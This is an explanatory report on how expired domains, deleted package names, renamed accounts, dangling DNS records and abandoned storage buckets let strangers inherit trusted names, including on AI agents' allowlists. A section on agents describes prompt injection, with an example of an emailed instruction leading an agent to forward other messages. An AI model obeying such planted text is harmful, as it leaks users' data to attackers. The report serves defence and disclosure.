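# Expired domains, packages, keys and plugins on trusted lists as a security risk for AI agents

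## How a trusted name can lose its owner

Much everyday software decides what to trust by name. A browser runs a script because it comes from a domain that the website's operator has approved, and a build tool installs a package because a developer once wrote its name in a file. A list of names that a system accepts without further checks is an *allowlist*. These names may be domains, packages, publishers or accounts, and few of them belong to anyone permanently. People stop paying for domains, delete packages and rename accounts, and companies close or merge. Someone else can then often claim the old name while it remains on allowlists. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser or an email client, depend on the same kinds of names, often with nobody watching each step.

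An allowlist entry reflects somebody's judgement, on a particular day, that whoever controlled a name was safe. The entry usually omits who that owner was, and it does not change when the owner does. For example, WICG's *Connection Allowlists*, a browser proposal from a community group that drafts web standards, lets a page's developer list address patterns, and the browser blocks and reports any attempt to connect to an address that matches none of them. Because the browser compares strings of characters, it can apply the list correctly and still connect to a domain that has passed to an owner the developer never assessed. A *lapsed name* is one that once had a legitimate owner and that somebody else can now claim, and *re-registration* is the act of claiming it.

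### Domains

Registering a domain is more like leasing it than buying it. The holder registers it through a registrar, a company that sells registrations. *FAQs for Registrants* (2018), from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, says the term is typically one to ten years. A registry, the operator of a whole ending such as .com, keeps the master record. For generic endings such as .com and .net, ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to send the holder two reminders, about a month and about a week before the term ends, and a third within five days after expiry if the holder has not renewed.

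When a domain's registration term ends, the registrar may delete the registration immediately or allow a grace period of 1 to 45 days in which the holder can still renew (Gutterman, 2018, *Do You Have a Domain Name?*). After the grace period, the registrar can delete the name, auction it or move it into its own portfolio. If it deletes the name, the former holder has 30 days, called the Redemption Grace Period, to restore it, possibly for a fee. The name is then pending for five days before the registry releases it to whoever asks first. *Domain Lifecycle*, a table published by the registry operator Nominet, gives the same maximum for each period. A generic domain that is deleted and not restored therefore becomes available to anyone between 35 and 80 days after it expires. Country-code domains have their own rules, and some give the holder a shorter recovery period or none.

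An expired domain normally stops working weeks before a stranger can take the name, which can alert people that it has lapsed. Under ICANN's policy, the registrar must normally interrupt the domain for at least the last eight days in which the holder can renew, and the registry must keep it switched off throughout the redemption period. If a shop's website or a firm's email uses the domain, somebody notices the outage and complains. But if a company has retired the service that ran there, and the domain remains only on another organisation's allowlist, an outage disturbs nobody. Renewal reminders go only to the holder, and the policy doesn't require notice to third parties who have listed the name. The holder may miss the reminders too, since a notice sent to a mailbox at an expired domain may never arrive, so ICANN's suggested practices include a second contact address outside the domain.

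Infoblox, a company that sells domain-name security products, also lost a domain this way. It reports in its 2026 study of expired domains that it failed to renew a domain it used internally. The new owner asked for $40,000 to return it. Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen above $52,000. An owner can also lose control of part of a domain without losing the domain itself. In a *subdomain takeover*, a stranger claims an abandoned cloud resource that one of the domain's DNS entries still points to.

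The same study has the best available figure for how often expired domains are re-registered. Infoblox observed about 65,000 a day in the first half of 2026. Of these, 50,400 had generic endings such as .com, and they made up nearly 20% of all new registrations under those endings. The share was 24.5% for .com and almost 30% for .net and .xyz. At that rate, close to 12 million domains are re-registered in half a year, equal to about 3% of the 401.6 million domains registered at the end of June, as reported in Verisign's *Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026).

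Infoblox has a commercial interest in the subject, but it explains its method. It keeps a record of every domain it has seen and counts a re-registration when a recorded domain reappears with a new creation date. This misses some changes of owner, because many country registries publish no creation dates, and a domain that changes hands before deletion, for example at a registrar's auction, usually keeps its original date. An auctioned domain can therefore look as though it has had the same owner for ten years, which makes age an unreliable way to spot lapsed names.

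Infoblox tried to determine how many of the 65,000 names are harmless but could not, so it gives no share. It compared ownership records, name-server changes and lists of known resale and parking services, and found that very different situations leave the same traces. For example, an investor may set up a domain so that it resembles ordinary hosting, and a business may buy one and leave it idle for weeks. Privacy services also hide the identities of many buyers. Infoblox says the buyers include investors who hope to resell and security researchers, including its own, who take names to keep them from criminals. Some of the names had no good reputation to inherit, since attackers also register domains in bulk and abandon them. The count measures how often names return to use, not how many attacks occurred. It also does not show how many of the names were on anyone's allowlist, which would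 be the most useful figure.

The new holder of an expired domain may receive email and web requests meant for the old owner. SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl ending, points out in *Used domain names are valuable* that suppliers, customers and online services may keep writing to the old addresses, and that the new holder can sometimes get into the old owner's accounts elsewhere by requesting password resets. Other people's web pages may also still load material from the domain. Infoblox describes a content-delivery domain, once used by a marketing service, that expired after a larger company bought the startup behind it. Major media sites kept embedding addresses at the domain, which returned nothing for years, and apparently nobody noticed. In February 2026 an actor that Infoblox calls Shady Squirrel acquired the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

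### Package names

A package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, is a public catalogue from which build tools download code by name. A package name has no annual fee or expiry date. It becomes available when its owner deletes the package, and the registry's administrators can also reassign it to somebody else.

Woodruff and Challande (2024) compared thirteen package registries in *PEP 763*, a formal proposal to the Python community, and found that nine prevent or restrict deletion by users while four allow it. PyPI was among the four, and its rule at the time was "completely unrestricted". *PEP 763* proposed limiting deletion to the first 72 hours after an upload. Its argument concerned broken builds and lost evidence more than re-registration, but one of its cases shows how easily users can miss a warning. The maintainers of a package called codecov deleted it in April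 2023 after a long period of deprecation warnings. The warnings had appeared in the logs of automated build systems, where few people saw them, and many users learned of the deletion when their builds failed. The proposal was withdrawn in September 2025 on the grounds that a Python standards document was not necessarily the right place to set PyPI's policy, which left open whether deletion should be limited.

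When an owner deletes a PyPI project, "the name becomes available" as a general rule, an administrator wrote in the forum thread *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?* In that case, however, a filter against names too similar to existing ones had blocked the new claimant, and the administrator had to release the name by hand. PyPI also refuses any file whose filename has appeared before. This gives some protection to users who practise *pinning*, or fixing a dependency to an exact version or content fingerprint. A user who asks for the newest version gets whatever the new owner has published.

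npm has stricter rules. An owner can remove a package in its first 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have only one maintainer. Nobody can ever reuse a combination of name and version, and after a complete removal, 24 hours must pass before anyone can publish new versions under the name. The written policy does not specify whether those versions must come from the former owner. These rules make sudden disappearances rarer, but npm checks only for dependants recorded in its registry. A tutorial, a company's private script or an agent's instructions can refer to a package without appearing in those records.

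Reassignment by administrators is slower and more careful. PyPI's policy on abandoned names took effect after Mangoba (2018) announced its acceptance. According to a reply in the same discussion, one beneficiary was the programming tool mypy, whose name had belonged to an old, inactive project with an owner who had not answered any email. A draft of the policy, *RFC 2*, required the candidate to show failed attempts to reach the owner and a notable existing project that needed the name. It barred any transfer that a reachable owner opposed. Human review of each request is a real safeguard, but after a transfer, an old list that includes the name will admit a different project.

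### Account names and redirects

On code-hosting sites, a project's address has two parts, the account name (the *namespace*) and the project name. On GitHub, the largest such site, an owner can change either part. Since 2013, GitHub has forwarded requests for the old address to the new one (*Repository redirects are here*, 2013), which prevents a lot of breakage for users.

The redirect can also cause a problem later. According to GitHub's *Username changes*, anyone can claim an old username after the change, and the redirect lasts only until the new holder creates a project with the same name as the old one. Suppose a developer renames an account and leaves a tool's old address in hundreds of scripts. The scripts keep working, so nobody corrects them. If another person later takes the old username and starts a project under the tool's old name, the scripts will fetch that person's code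 from the same address. When a domain expires, the interruption of service warns at least some users, but a working redirect gives them no such warning. GitHub advises owners to update every stored address after a rename.

When someone deletes a GitHub account, anyone may use its name after 90 days, according to GitHub's *Personal account reference*. The deletion also removes the account's projects, so requests for them fail in the meantime.

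GitHub has closed part of this gap. According to its *Username reference*, it permanently retires the combination of old account and project name if the project was public and had more than 100 clones (copies that users download) in the week before the change. It does the same for projects that had more than 100 uses that week in GitHub Actions, its automation service, or that contain an action from GitHub's marketplace. Public container images, which are packaged programs ready to run, have a separate threshold of 5,000 downloads. These rules protect the names whose capture would do the most immediate damage, but an old project that a few dozen firms depend on and fetch once a month may never reach the threshold. If a renamed project hosts an action, GitHub does not redirect calls to it, according to *Renaming a repository*, and the user's workflow stops with an error, which is inconvenient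 but probably better for security.

### Trusted lists in browsers and agents

The Content Security Policy (CSP) is one of the most common allowlists on the web. A website sends it along with a page to list the sources from which the browser may load scripts, images and other content. In an example from web.dev's *Content security policy*, a site permits scripts only from its own address and one Google host, so the browser does not run a script that an attacker inserts from anywhere else. Under W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, a bare host name matches everything on that host, and a wildcard matches its subdomains at any depth. A developer can instead list a digest, a fingerprint of one script's exact content, and a new owner of the domain could not make a different script match it. W3C describes CSP as a second layer of defence, to limit the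 harm when other precautions fail.

Expired domains do appear in these policies. *Complex Security Policy?*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over several years. More than 13% of the sites that tried to control scripts had listed domains that had expired, contained obvious typing errors or led to private network addresses, according to a passage from the paper in the notes *Deployed CSP Analysis*. The figure combines three faults, so the share with expired domains alone may be much lower, and the paper dates from 2020. Still, it shows that well-resourced sites make the mistake. ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent product that researchers disclosed in 2025, depended on an expired domain in such a policy.

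A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a program that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and its inputs. When the model's output requests a tool, for example to open a web page or run a command, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop continues until the task is complete or a limit stops it. An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that adds an ability such as filling in a certain kind of form. The agent commonly starts with a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when a task needs them. People share skills through catalogues and code-hosting accounts, so installing one often means fetching a folder by name. Whoever controls that name can influence what the agent does, because the folder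 contains instructions for the agent.

*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. It can happen because the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text. Developers mark the parts and train models to respect the marks, but the separation is unreliable. An agent asked to summarise an email may find in it an instruction to forward other messages, and may comply. As a common precaution, operators use allowlists to restrict the sources the agent reads, which helps keep hostile text out, and the addresses to which it can send data, which limits the damage if hostile text gets in. A lapsed name on either list weakens the precaution without any change to the agent or its settings.

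### Four failures that look alike

Accounts of attacks through trusted names often group together failures that need different remedies. With a lapsed name, the trusted-list entry was correct when it was written, but the owner has since gone and a new holder has obtained the name by ordinary means, without breaking into anything.

ITPro's *New Revival Hijack technique leaves 22,000 PyPI projects vulnerable to attacks* distinguishes re-registering a deleted package name from *typosquatting*, in which an attacker registers a name that differs from a popular one by perhaps a single letter and waits for a developer to mistype or misread it. An allowlist that requires an exact match blocks look-alike names, unless someone has added the misspelling to the list, but it doesn't block a re-registered name, because that name is identical to the one on the list.

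Sometimes an intruder controls a name that its rightful owner still holds. Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (2026) describes attackers who gained access to government and school domains and used their reputation to promote illegal gambling sites. Attackers also compromised the popular Python packages LiteLLM and Telnyx, according to an LWN news item that LinuxBot reposted in *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*. Both projects had used an outside build component through a reference whose contents could change. In July 2026 PyPI began to refuse new files for any release more than 14 days old, which PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) presents as protection for users when attackers compromise a project. Checking whether a registration has expired would not detect these takeovers, nor would it detect a sale, in which the owner hands over the name willingly and the registration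 continues without a break. Domains that a registrar auctions before deletion are harder to classify, because the old owner has let the domain go but the public record resembles that of a sale.

A *never-owned name* appears in documents or in a language model's output although nobody ever registered it. It may be a placeholder that an author thought harmless, a package that a company planned but never published, or an address that a model made up. Never-owned names are the closest relatives of lapsed names, the main subject here, because in both cases a trusted text contains a name that a stranger can register. However, a lapsed name had an owner who could have renewed it, and it often has a record with which a careful system could compare the present holder. A never-owned name has no such record, and registries treat the first person to register it as its legitimate owner.

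## Abandoned DNS records, storage buckets and script domains

Browsers and mail programs look up a domain's records in the domain name system (DNS) to find which machine to contact. Many of those records point to servers or services that the domain's owner only rents, and another customer may later be able to rent the same ones. A subdomain takeover begins with a *dangling DNS record*, which still points to a server or cloud resource that the domain's owner has given up.

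### How a stranger inherits a subdomain

Suppose a firm called Northfield Tools owns the domain northfield.example. For an open day, its marketing team builds a small website with a cloud provider and chooses the address northfield-openday.cloud.example. That is too long for a poster, so the IT department creates the subdomain openday.northfield.example with a CNAME record, a DNS entry that makes one name an alias of another. Visitors who type the shorter address now reach the cloud site.

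After the event, the team deletes the site to save the monthly fee. Nobody tells the IT department, so the DNS record stays. The short address now leads to an error message, which hardly anyone sees. Unless the cloud provider holds back the name northfield-openday, another customer can create a site with it. The short address then shows that customer's pages, even though Northfield still owns its domain and the customer has not broken into anything.

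*Forgotten & Reclaimed*, by Bracciale, Coni and colleagues, describes nearly the same sequence, based on a case they found while scanning Italian medical websites. SIDN's *Tidy up your DNS!* also names short-lived campaign sites as a source of forgotten records. A domain registration has a renewal date and reminders, but "there is no expiry date on a CNAME record," as the researcher Alex Shakhov points out in Creative Collaboration's *Why are top university websites serving porn?* (2026), and nobody receives an alert when the target stops responding.

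Visitors and search engines treat the subdomain as Northfield's own. The stranger can also get a valid security certificate for it, so browsers show an ordinary encrypted connection. Liu, Hao and Wang warned of this in *All Your DNS Records Point to Us* in 2016, when free, automated certificate authorities were new.

Cookies can make a takeover more serious. When a customer logs in, a website usually stores a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with later requests as proof of the login. The website can restrict the cookie to one host or set it for the whole domain. If Northfield's shop sets its login cookie for all of northfield.example, the browser also sends it to openday.northfield.example, where the stranger may be able to copy it and act as the customer. The SameSite setting, which withholds cookies from requests that start on other websites, doesn't help here because browsers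 treat all subdomains of a registered domain as the same site.

Any rule that accepts every subdomain has a similar weakness. If Northfield's Content Security Policy allows scripts from all addresses under northfield.example, it allows the stranger's scripts too. A rule that lets any Northfield subdomain read data from the shop also lets the stranger read it, and a mail filter that allowlists the whole domain also accepts the stranger's mail. These rules cover the open-day site only because someone used a wildcard, and nobody ever assessed the site for any of these purposes.

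Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues (2021) worked out these effects in detail in *Can I take Your Subdomain?*. Squarcina says in PortSwigger's *‘The same-site security boundary is becoming more and more relevant’* that a subdomain's new holder can attempt attacks "not available to a standard web attacker". How much the holder can do depends on the resource. For example, someone who controls a whole server can read cookies sent to it, while a customer of a simple page-hosting service may control only the page's content.

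### How many subdomains are open to takeover

Liu, Hao and Wang made an early attempt to count dangling records. They examined the main domains of sites that appeared among the million most popular between 2010 and 2016, along with about 570,000 subdomains belonging to 10,000 popular sites, 2,700 American educational domains and 1,700 American government domains. They looked for records that pointed to released addresses in the Amazon and Microsoft clouds, to abandoned accounts at nine outside services, or to expired domains.

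Liu and colleagues confirmed 791 dangling records and found another 5,982 that were probably dangling. Each of the probable ones pointed to a cloud address that had failed to respond in two scans a month apart, which suggested but did not prove that the customer had released it. In the three groups of subdomains, the confirmed records affected 277 of the popular sites (2.8% of that group), 52 educational domains (1.9%) and six government domains (0.4%). More than half of the main domains that pointed to released cloud addresses belonged to startups. In the cases they examined, the startup had closed, changed its name or joined another company, and somebody was still renewing the domain.

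The study also showed that the risk depends heavily on the provider. Many services let a customer claim an outside domain by entering it in an account, and most of the web services in the study did not check the claim. A service can check by asking the customer to add a random value to the domain's DNS records, which only someone who controls those records can do. Most email services already did this, probably because they were concerned about spammers.

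Squarcina and colleagues examined 50,000 of the most visited sites five years later and found 26 million subdomains, of which 1,520 were vulnerable. These belonged to 887 sites, or 1.8% of the sample. According to TU Wien, the university where most of the team worked, the affected sites included cnn.com and harvard.edu, and universities were especially exposed because they have so many subdomains. The researchers contacted the owners, but the problem persisted six months later. One provider, the shop-building service Shopify, changed its rules in April 2021 so that one shop could no longer claim the "www" address of another.

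Neither study can serve as a current estimate. About 93% of the Amazon addresses that Liu and colleagues confirmed came from an older pool that Amazon had already closed to new accounts, and some providers have since added protections. Exposure also varies between one company's products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says on its security blog that any customer can claim the name of a deleted environment in Elastic Beanstalk, its application-hosting service. It says its private networks and virtual machines do not carry this risk because they have no public names that another customer could claim. That assurance concerns names, but the Amazon records in the 2016 study pointed to released numerical addresses.

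In a study presented in February 2025, Bracciale and colleagues scanned 3,219 domains of Italian hospitals, clinics and other medical organisations, with 59,655 working subdomains, and compared the responses with the known error messages of 73 providers. They found 566 dangling subdomains, almost 1% of those scanned, but only four that a stranger could exploit. During the study, an Indonesian online shop took over one of the four, which belonged to a prominent medical institution.

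The difference between 566 and four matters when reading other figures on the subject, because a dangling record, though a sign of poor maintenance, is dangerous only if the provider lets somebody else claim the abandoned resource. The Italian team found about one exploitable subdomain in 15,000, and Squarcina's team found about one in 17,000. Four cases are far too few to establish a rate, and the two teams tested different providers, so the similar results may be a coincidence. Both still suggest that any one subdomain is rarely at risk, and that large organisations have a problem mainly because they own thousands of them.

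*Danglegeddon* (2026), a report by Silent Push, which sells DNS monitoring, gives much higher numbers. It covers about 12,500 domains, including those of government bodies and Fortune 500 companies. The company chose organisations that invite outsiders to report security flaws, so the sample is not random. It found 85,254 dangling records, narrowed them to about 16,000 subdomains worth reviewing, and says it "automated the takeover" of 4,000. Another 7,000 needed further checks, and 5,000 were safe because of the provider's precautions. The report's wording places the 5,000 among the 7,000, but the three figures add up to 16,000 only if the groups are separate.

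It is also unclear whether Silent Push took over 4,000 subdomains or only prepared software that could have done so. It describes demonstrations at four organisations in detail, and elsewhere says it was "one button away" from a mass takeover. Its projections of damage to banks and armed forces rest on those organisations' general dependence on Microsoft's cloud, which is little evidence of what an attacker could do with one forgotten subdomain. Silent Push acknowledges that a takeover is a foothold and that an attacker needs further mistakes by the organisation to reach internal systems. SentinelOne, another security company, reports in *Re-Assessing Risk* that it warned clients of more than 1,250 possible takeovers in a year. It doesn't give the number of clients or subdomains it monitored, so the figure shows only that such cases are routine.

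### Criminal use

Liu and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had already exploited the records they found, but later researchers looked for abuse directly. *Abuse of dangling DNS records on cloud platforms* (2024), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports 20,904 hijacks that hosted malicious content on 12 cloud platforms between 2020 and 2023. The domains had 219 different endings. Criminals often want the subdomain for its position in search results. Bracciale and colleagues cite a large study in which manipulation of search rankings accounted for 75% of the abuse.

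One of the best-documented campaigns came to light in February 2025, when the journalist Brian Krebs noticed that a website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was hosting dozens of links to pornographic videos. He alerted the company Infoblox, whose findings Portal and Burton (2025) describe in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking*. The links were on a subdomain whose name suggested an old software test, and its CNAME record pointed to a site in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The CDC had abandoned that site, and somebody had created a new one with the same name.

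Infoblox has traced this activity back to at least December 2023 and calls the actor behind it Hazy Hawk. The victims include dozens of large organisations, among them government bodies, universities such as Berkeley and University College London, and the accounting firms Deloitte and PwC. In November 2024, Hazy Hawk took over the address of a French government website for the Olympic Games. The government had shut down the site after the event without removing its DNS record.

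Hazy Hawk places hundreds of pages on a captured subdomain, and they rank higher in search results because of the parent organisation's reputation. Advertising systems then redirect anyone who clicks on a page to a destination chosen by device and location. Some visitors reach fake virus warnings or gift-card scams, and some agree to browser notifications that keep bringing them more. When the researchers visited a CDC link through a VPN, they saw only a message saying that a proxy had been detected. This filtering makes the operation harder to investigate. Portal and Burton found it remarkable that someone with access to such respected names used them for ordinary fraud rather than espionage.

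Infoblox's commercial interest matters less here, because its account of the CDC case gives the chain of DNS records and the abuse was visible in public search results. The actor's identity is less certain, because Infoblox defines Hazy Hawk by its technique and allows that one party may capture the subdomains as a service for several others. Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* rates the actor's prevalence as "uncommon".

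In an article that HEAL Security reposted, Shakhov reports that scammers were similarly abusing hundreds of subdomains at 34 or more universities in 2026. A separate researcher links the activity to Hazy Hawk. One address in the article leads to an upload folder on a university's working website. That looks like a different weakness, so dangling records may not explain every case.

Sources disagree about how much effort such captures require. Portal and Burton think Hazy Hawk probably pays for historical DNS data and checks many candidates by hand, because each cloud provider responds differently when a resource is missing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrote in 2026 that such groups reportedly automate the search. Silent Push says it had working takeover software within hours, using scripts written by the AI model Claude Opus 5. The need for manual work may therefore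 no longer protect anyone, although Silent Push already owned the DNS data, which was the other obstacle Infoblox described.

### Storage buckets that software still calls

With cloud storage, a stranger can receive requests meant for an organisation even if its DNS records are correct. A *bucket* is a named storage space in Amazon's S3 service. Its name forms part of a web address, which developers often write into programs, installation guides and update tools. If the owner deletes the bucket, another customer may be able to create one with the same name. Programs that still contain the address will then request files from the new owner's bucket.

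The security company watchTowr tested how often this happens and published the results in February 2025 in *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look Amateur*. Starting in November 2024, its researchers searched for references to deleted buckets that had apparently belonged to governments, large companies, technology firms or major open-source projects. They took over about 150 of these buckets, recorded every request and, by their account, sent nothing harmful in return. The test cost a little over $400, and the buckets received more than eight million requests in two months.

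The requests were for software updates, ready-to-run programs, virtual machine disk images, website scripts, templates for setting up cloud systems and other files. They came from government networks in the United States (including NASA), the United Kingdom, Poland, Australia, South Korea and other countries, as well as from military networks, Fortune 500 companies, banks, universities and security firms. A 2012 security notice on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still linked to a software patch in one of the buckets. CISA removed the link when watchTowr reported it.

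One open-source project had deleted a bucket's address from its documentation in March 2015, but requests for the project's installer were still arriving more than nine years later. Almost 3,000 internet addresses requested files for the desktop app of a social network that had closed in 2021, presumably because the app was still installed on many of those machines and kept checking for updates.

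In nearly every case the logs recorded only the requester's IP address, and the researchers inferred the organisation from public records of who holds that address. A request from a university's network might come from a central server or a student's laptop. The total also counts requests, not machines, and an updater that checks every day can generate dozens. More than a million requests were for small files that list the components a program needs when developers build it.

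A request also doesn't show that the requester would have run what it received. Two common Linux update tools verify a digital signature before installing anything, so a false update from the bucket would have failed. A widely used updater for Mac applications also rejects programs that the original developer has not signed, although an attacker could still have used its release notes to persuade a user to download something manually. Other requests may have been routine checks. The researchers cite a request for a virtual-machine image as an example of someone building a machine from an abandoned source, but the requesting program identified itself as a "verifier", so it may only have been testing whether the link worked.

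Other cases provide better evidence of danger. One bucket received many requests for configuration files from what appeared to be newly started VPN appliances, the devices that let employees connect to a company's network from outside. Whoever supplies such a file controls the appliance. Some requests to the appliance vendor's buckets included account names belonging to its own employees, so the researchers could tell who was making them, which they usually couldn't do. They also found a public build script that downloaded a program from an abandoned bucket and packaged it without checking it. These cases support the conclusion that an attacker could have got into some important systems, but they aren't enough to determine how many.

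The security technologist Bruce Schneier notes in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* (2025) that a software maker that loses its update bucket also loses the means of sending users a fix, and often can no longer tell which installations are affected. After publishing its study, watchTowr could not simply give up the bucket names, because anyone could then have taken them. AWS agreed to take over most of the buckets and prevent others from registering them, and a few went back to vendors the researchers already knew.

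### Script domains

Many websites load scripts from domains that other organisations run. Every time somebody opens such a page, the browser fetches the script and gives it the same powers as the site's own code, so it can, for instance, read what a visitor types into a form. The outside server can send different versions to different visitors, so an automated scanner may receive a clean copy while a shopper on a phone receives a malicious one. If the domain gets a new owner, the website's operator has no update to review and may not notice the change.

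The best-known example is Polyfill.io, a domain that supplied a script to help older browsers run newer websites. More than 110,000 sites loaded it. The domain changed hands, and in June 2024 it began redirecting some mobile visitors to other sites, according to The Hacker News' *An Abandoned CDN Domain Was Re-Registered. Thousands of Sites Still Call It* (2026). Attackers did this without hacking the sites that loaded the script, whose operators had added one line of code, often years before, and left it there.

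The polyfill.io case shows how much harm a new owner can do with a name that many sites already trust. The domain never lapsed, because its owner transferred it to another party, so the case is not evidence of how often names lapse or what happens when they do. A tool that warned website operators about expired domains would not have caught the change, and neither would an operator who typed the address to see whether it still worked. The figure of 110,000 counts the sites that loaded the script, and the number of people it redirected could be much smaller or larger.

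The same article describes a domain that did lapse. It had belonged to a content delivery network, a service that stores copies of files on many servers so that pages load quickly. The network closed, its domain expired, and in July 2025 somebody registered it again. The new owner has set the DNS records to direct every subdomain to their servers. Thousands of websites, code repositories and documentation pages still contain addresses under the domain.

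The actor called Shady Squirrel used a similar lapsed domain to spread malware, but the worst The Hacker News has reported from this one so far is a page full of advertisements that offers to download media files. The article promotes Report URI, a service that collects browser security reports, and doesn't explain how the "thousands" were counted. The count also combines live pages that load a script from the domain, which are exposed each time someone visits, with addresses in documentation pages, which do nothing until a reader or a program follows them.

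## Package names, dependency confusion and expired maintainer email domains

Programmers also download outside code with a *package manager*, usually when they build or update a program. Python's package manager is pip, while npm is both a registry and the program that downloads from it. A stranger who can publish under a trusted package name can therefore get code onto developers' computers and the servers that build software, which often hold passwords and keys for other systems.

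### From a package name to running code

In most projects, a file lists the packages that the program needs, each with a name and a range of acceptable versions. The package manager looks up each name in a registry and downloads the newest version in the range. It then does the same for each package's own dependencies, and for theirs. A project can depend on hundreds of packages this way, most of which its developers have never looked at.

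Some of the downloaded code may run during installation, through install scripts. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) found these scripts in 2.2% of the 1.5 million npm packages it analysed, but in almost 94% of a separate set of 3,635 malicious ones. Version 12 of npm turns install scripts off by default, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. The new default doesn't affect the rest of a package's code, which runs when a program loads it.

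The package manager relies on the registry to accept new versions only from accounts with the right to publish them. It doesn't check whether a name still belongs to the person the developer had in mind. A stranger can get publishing rights by claiming a name that a company uses only internally, getting into a maintainer's account, or registering a name that its owner has deleted.

### One name in two registries

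Companies also write packages for their own use and keep them in private registries. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) gives the example of an internal package called foo. On the public registry, that name may belong to somebody else or be unclaimed. The project's file contains only the name, so the package manager's settings determine which foo is installed. One of pip's options makes it check both registries and install the package with the higher version number, as Willison noted in *10th February 2021* (2021). With that option, pip installs a public package with the same name and a higher number instead of the company's own.

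When a public package and an internal one share a name, a registry can supply the wrong one even without an attacker. In GitHub's example, a company installs a public package that depends on the public package foo, but the company's registry supplies its internal foo instead, and the build breaks.

In 2020, the security researcher Alex Birsan investigated whether outsiders could exploit the ambiguity, which he called *dependency confusion*. According to SecurityWeek's *Software Dependencies Exposed Microsoft, Apple to High-Impact Attacks*, he found hundreds of JavaScript package names that companies used but nobody had claimed on npm. Companies had often revealed the names by accident, for instance in code published with their websites. He uploaded his own packages under these names, and extended the test to the Python and Ruby registries. Each package reported the username, the machine's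 name and the folder in which it ran. Birsan says he collected only these details and the IP address, which were enough for a company's security team to find the machine. All the companies had allowed such tests, either through private agreements or bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

More than 35 organisations were vulnerable, most of them with over 1,000 employees. They included Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Yelp and Uber. Microsoft paid Birsan $40,000, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify paid $30,000 each. About 75% of the reports came from npm packages, but JavaScript names were also the easiest to find, so npm was not necessarily the weakest registry. SecurityWeek doesn't give the number of companies he tried, so we can't calculate a success rate. The result is still stronger evidence than most studies in this field provide, because Birsan's code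 ran on the companies' machines, while most other studies count names that somebody could have claimed.

In February 2021, Microsoft changed Azure Artifacts, its service for private packages, to block public versions of a package if an internal version already existed (Omokoh, 2021, *Changes to Azure Artifacts Upstream Behavior*). The block was on by default, and some developers complained in the comments. One had spent an hour on failed builds and thought the feature should be optional. Another could no longer get many public packages because an internal source contained old copies of them. Omokoh replied that Microsoft had put security ahead of possible disruption because the weakness was now public. Customers can turn the block off.

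GitHub, which owns npm, recommended *scopes*. A scope is a prefix such as @mycompany, and only the user or organisation that holds it can publish packages under it on the public registry. The company has to register the scope there as well as use it internally. A misconfigured build then fails instead of silently fetching a stranger's code. Adopting scopes means renaming existing packages, which GitHub admits can be a big undertaking. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* acknowledges that the registry cannot detect dependency confusion and asks people to report it, so companies that don't use scopes have to rely largely on their own settings.

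Dependency confusion exploits unclaimed package names more than lapsed ones. The company owned foo in its private registry, but nobody owned it in the public one, so no expiry or deletion could have triggered a warning. A company can prevent this by claiming the public name once or by specifying which registry its projects must use. GitHub describes a variant that involves a lapse. If a company deletes an internal package it no longer needs, its private registry may start passing requests for that name to the public one. Any machine that still requests the package would then get whatever a stranger had published under that name.

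Unclaimed package names can also come from other sources. SLSA (2024), an industry project on software supply chain security, mentions names that are popular in another programming language's registry and names made up by language models. Instructions written for AI agents may also include package names that nobody has registered.

### Maintainers' expired email domains

A package can keep the same name and owner account after a stranger takes over that account. Package registries let maintainers publish through accounts tied to email addresses, and they send password reset links to those addresses. If a maintainer's email domain expires, whoever registers it next can request a reset link and receive it. The Hacker Blog's *"Zero-Days" Without Incident* suggests that few developers consider this when they choose a custom domain for email. Two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a code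 or physical key as well as the password, normally prevents a takeover by email alone.

In May 2022, somebody took over ctx, a small Python package, by registering the expired domain of its owner's email address. *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project*, Python Security's official incident report, gives a detailed timeline. The owner had released nothing since 2014 and had no 2FA. The attacker registered the domain at 18:40 UTC on 14 May and reset the owner's password 12 minutes later. The first malicious version appeared less than half an hour after that. It collected the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and sent them to an outside server.

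Malicious versions of ctx remained on PyPI until 24 May, when several people reported them. An administrator removed the project, froze the account and blocked the name. Python Security estimates 27,000 malicious downloads, but this figure doesn't reliably show how many victims there were, because the package already had about 1,600 downloads a day and most of the increase came from mirrors, servers that copy the registry automatically. Requests from ordinary installation programs didn't rise. Only one other PyPI project was known to depend on ctx.

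During the attack, the intruder removed the original files and within minutes uploaded new ones with the same version number and slightly different filenames. A user who asked for exactly that version could have received malicious code, unless they had also recorded the original file's fingerprint. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team, says that on PyPI in general, the contents of a version can change even though a published file cannot.

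Zahan and colleagues had already tried to count the npm accounts with this weakness. Four of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate npm's problems. In June 2021 they collected the public records of 1.63 million packages, whose maintainers used about 93,000 email domains. A bulk search at the registrar GoDaddy listed 5,346 of these domains as available. The researchers checked a random 50 and found that 33 were not for sale, so they went through the whole list by hand. That left 2,818 domains, or about 3% of the 93,000. Maintainers with addresses at these domains owned 8,494 packages. The bulk search may also have missed some expired domains.

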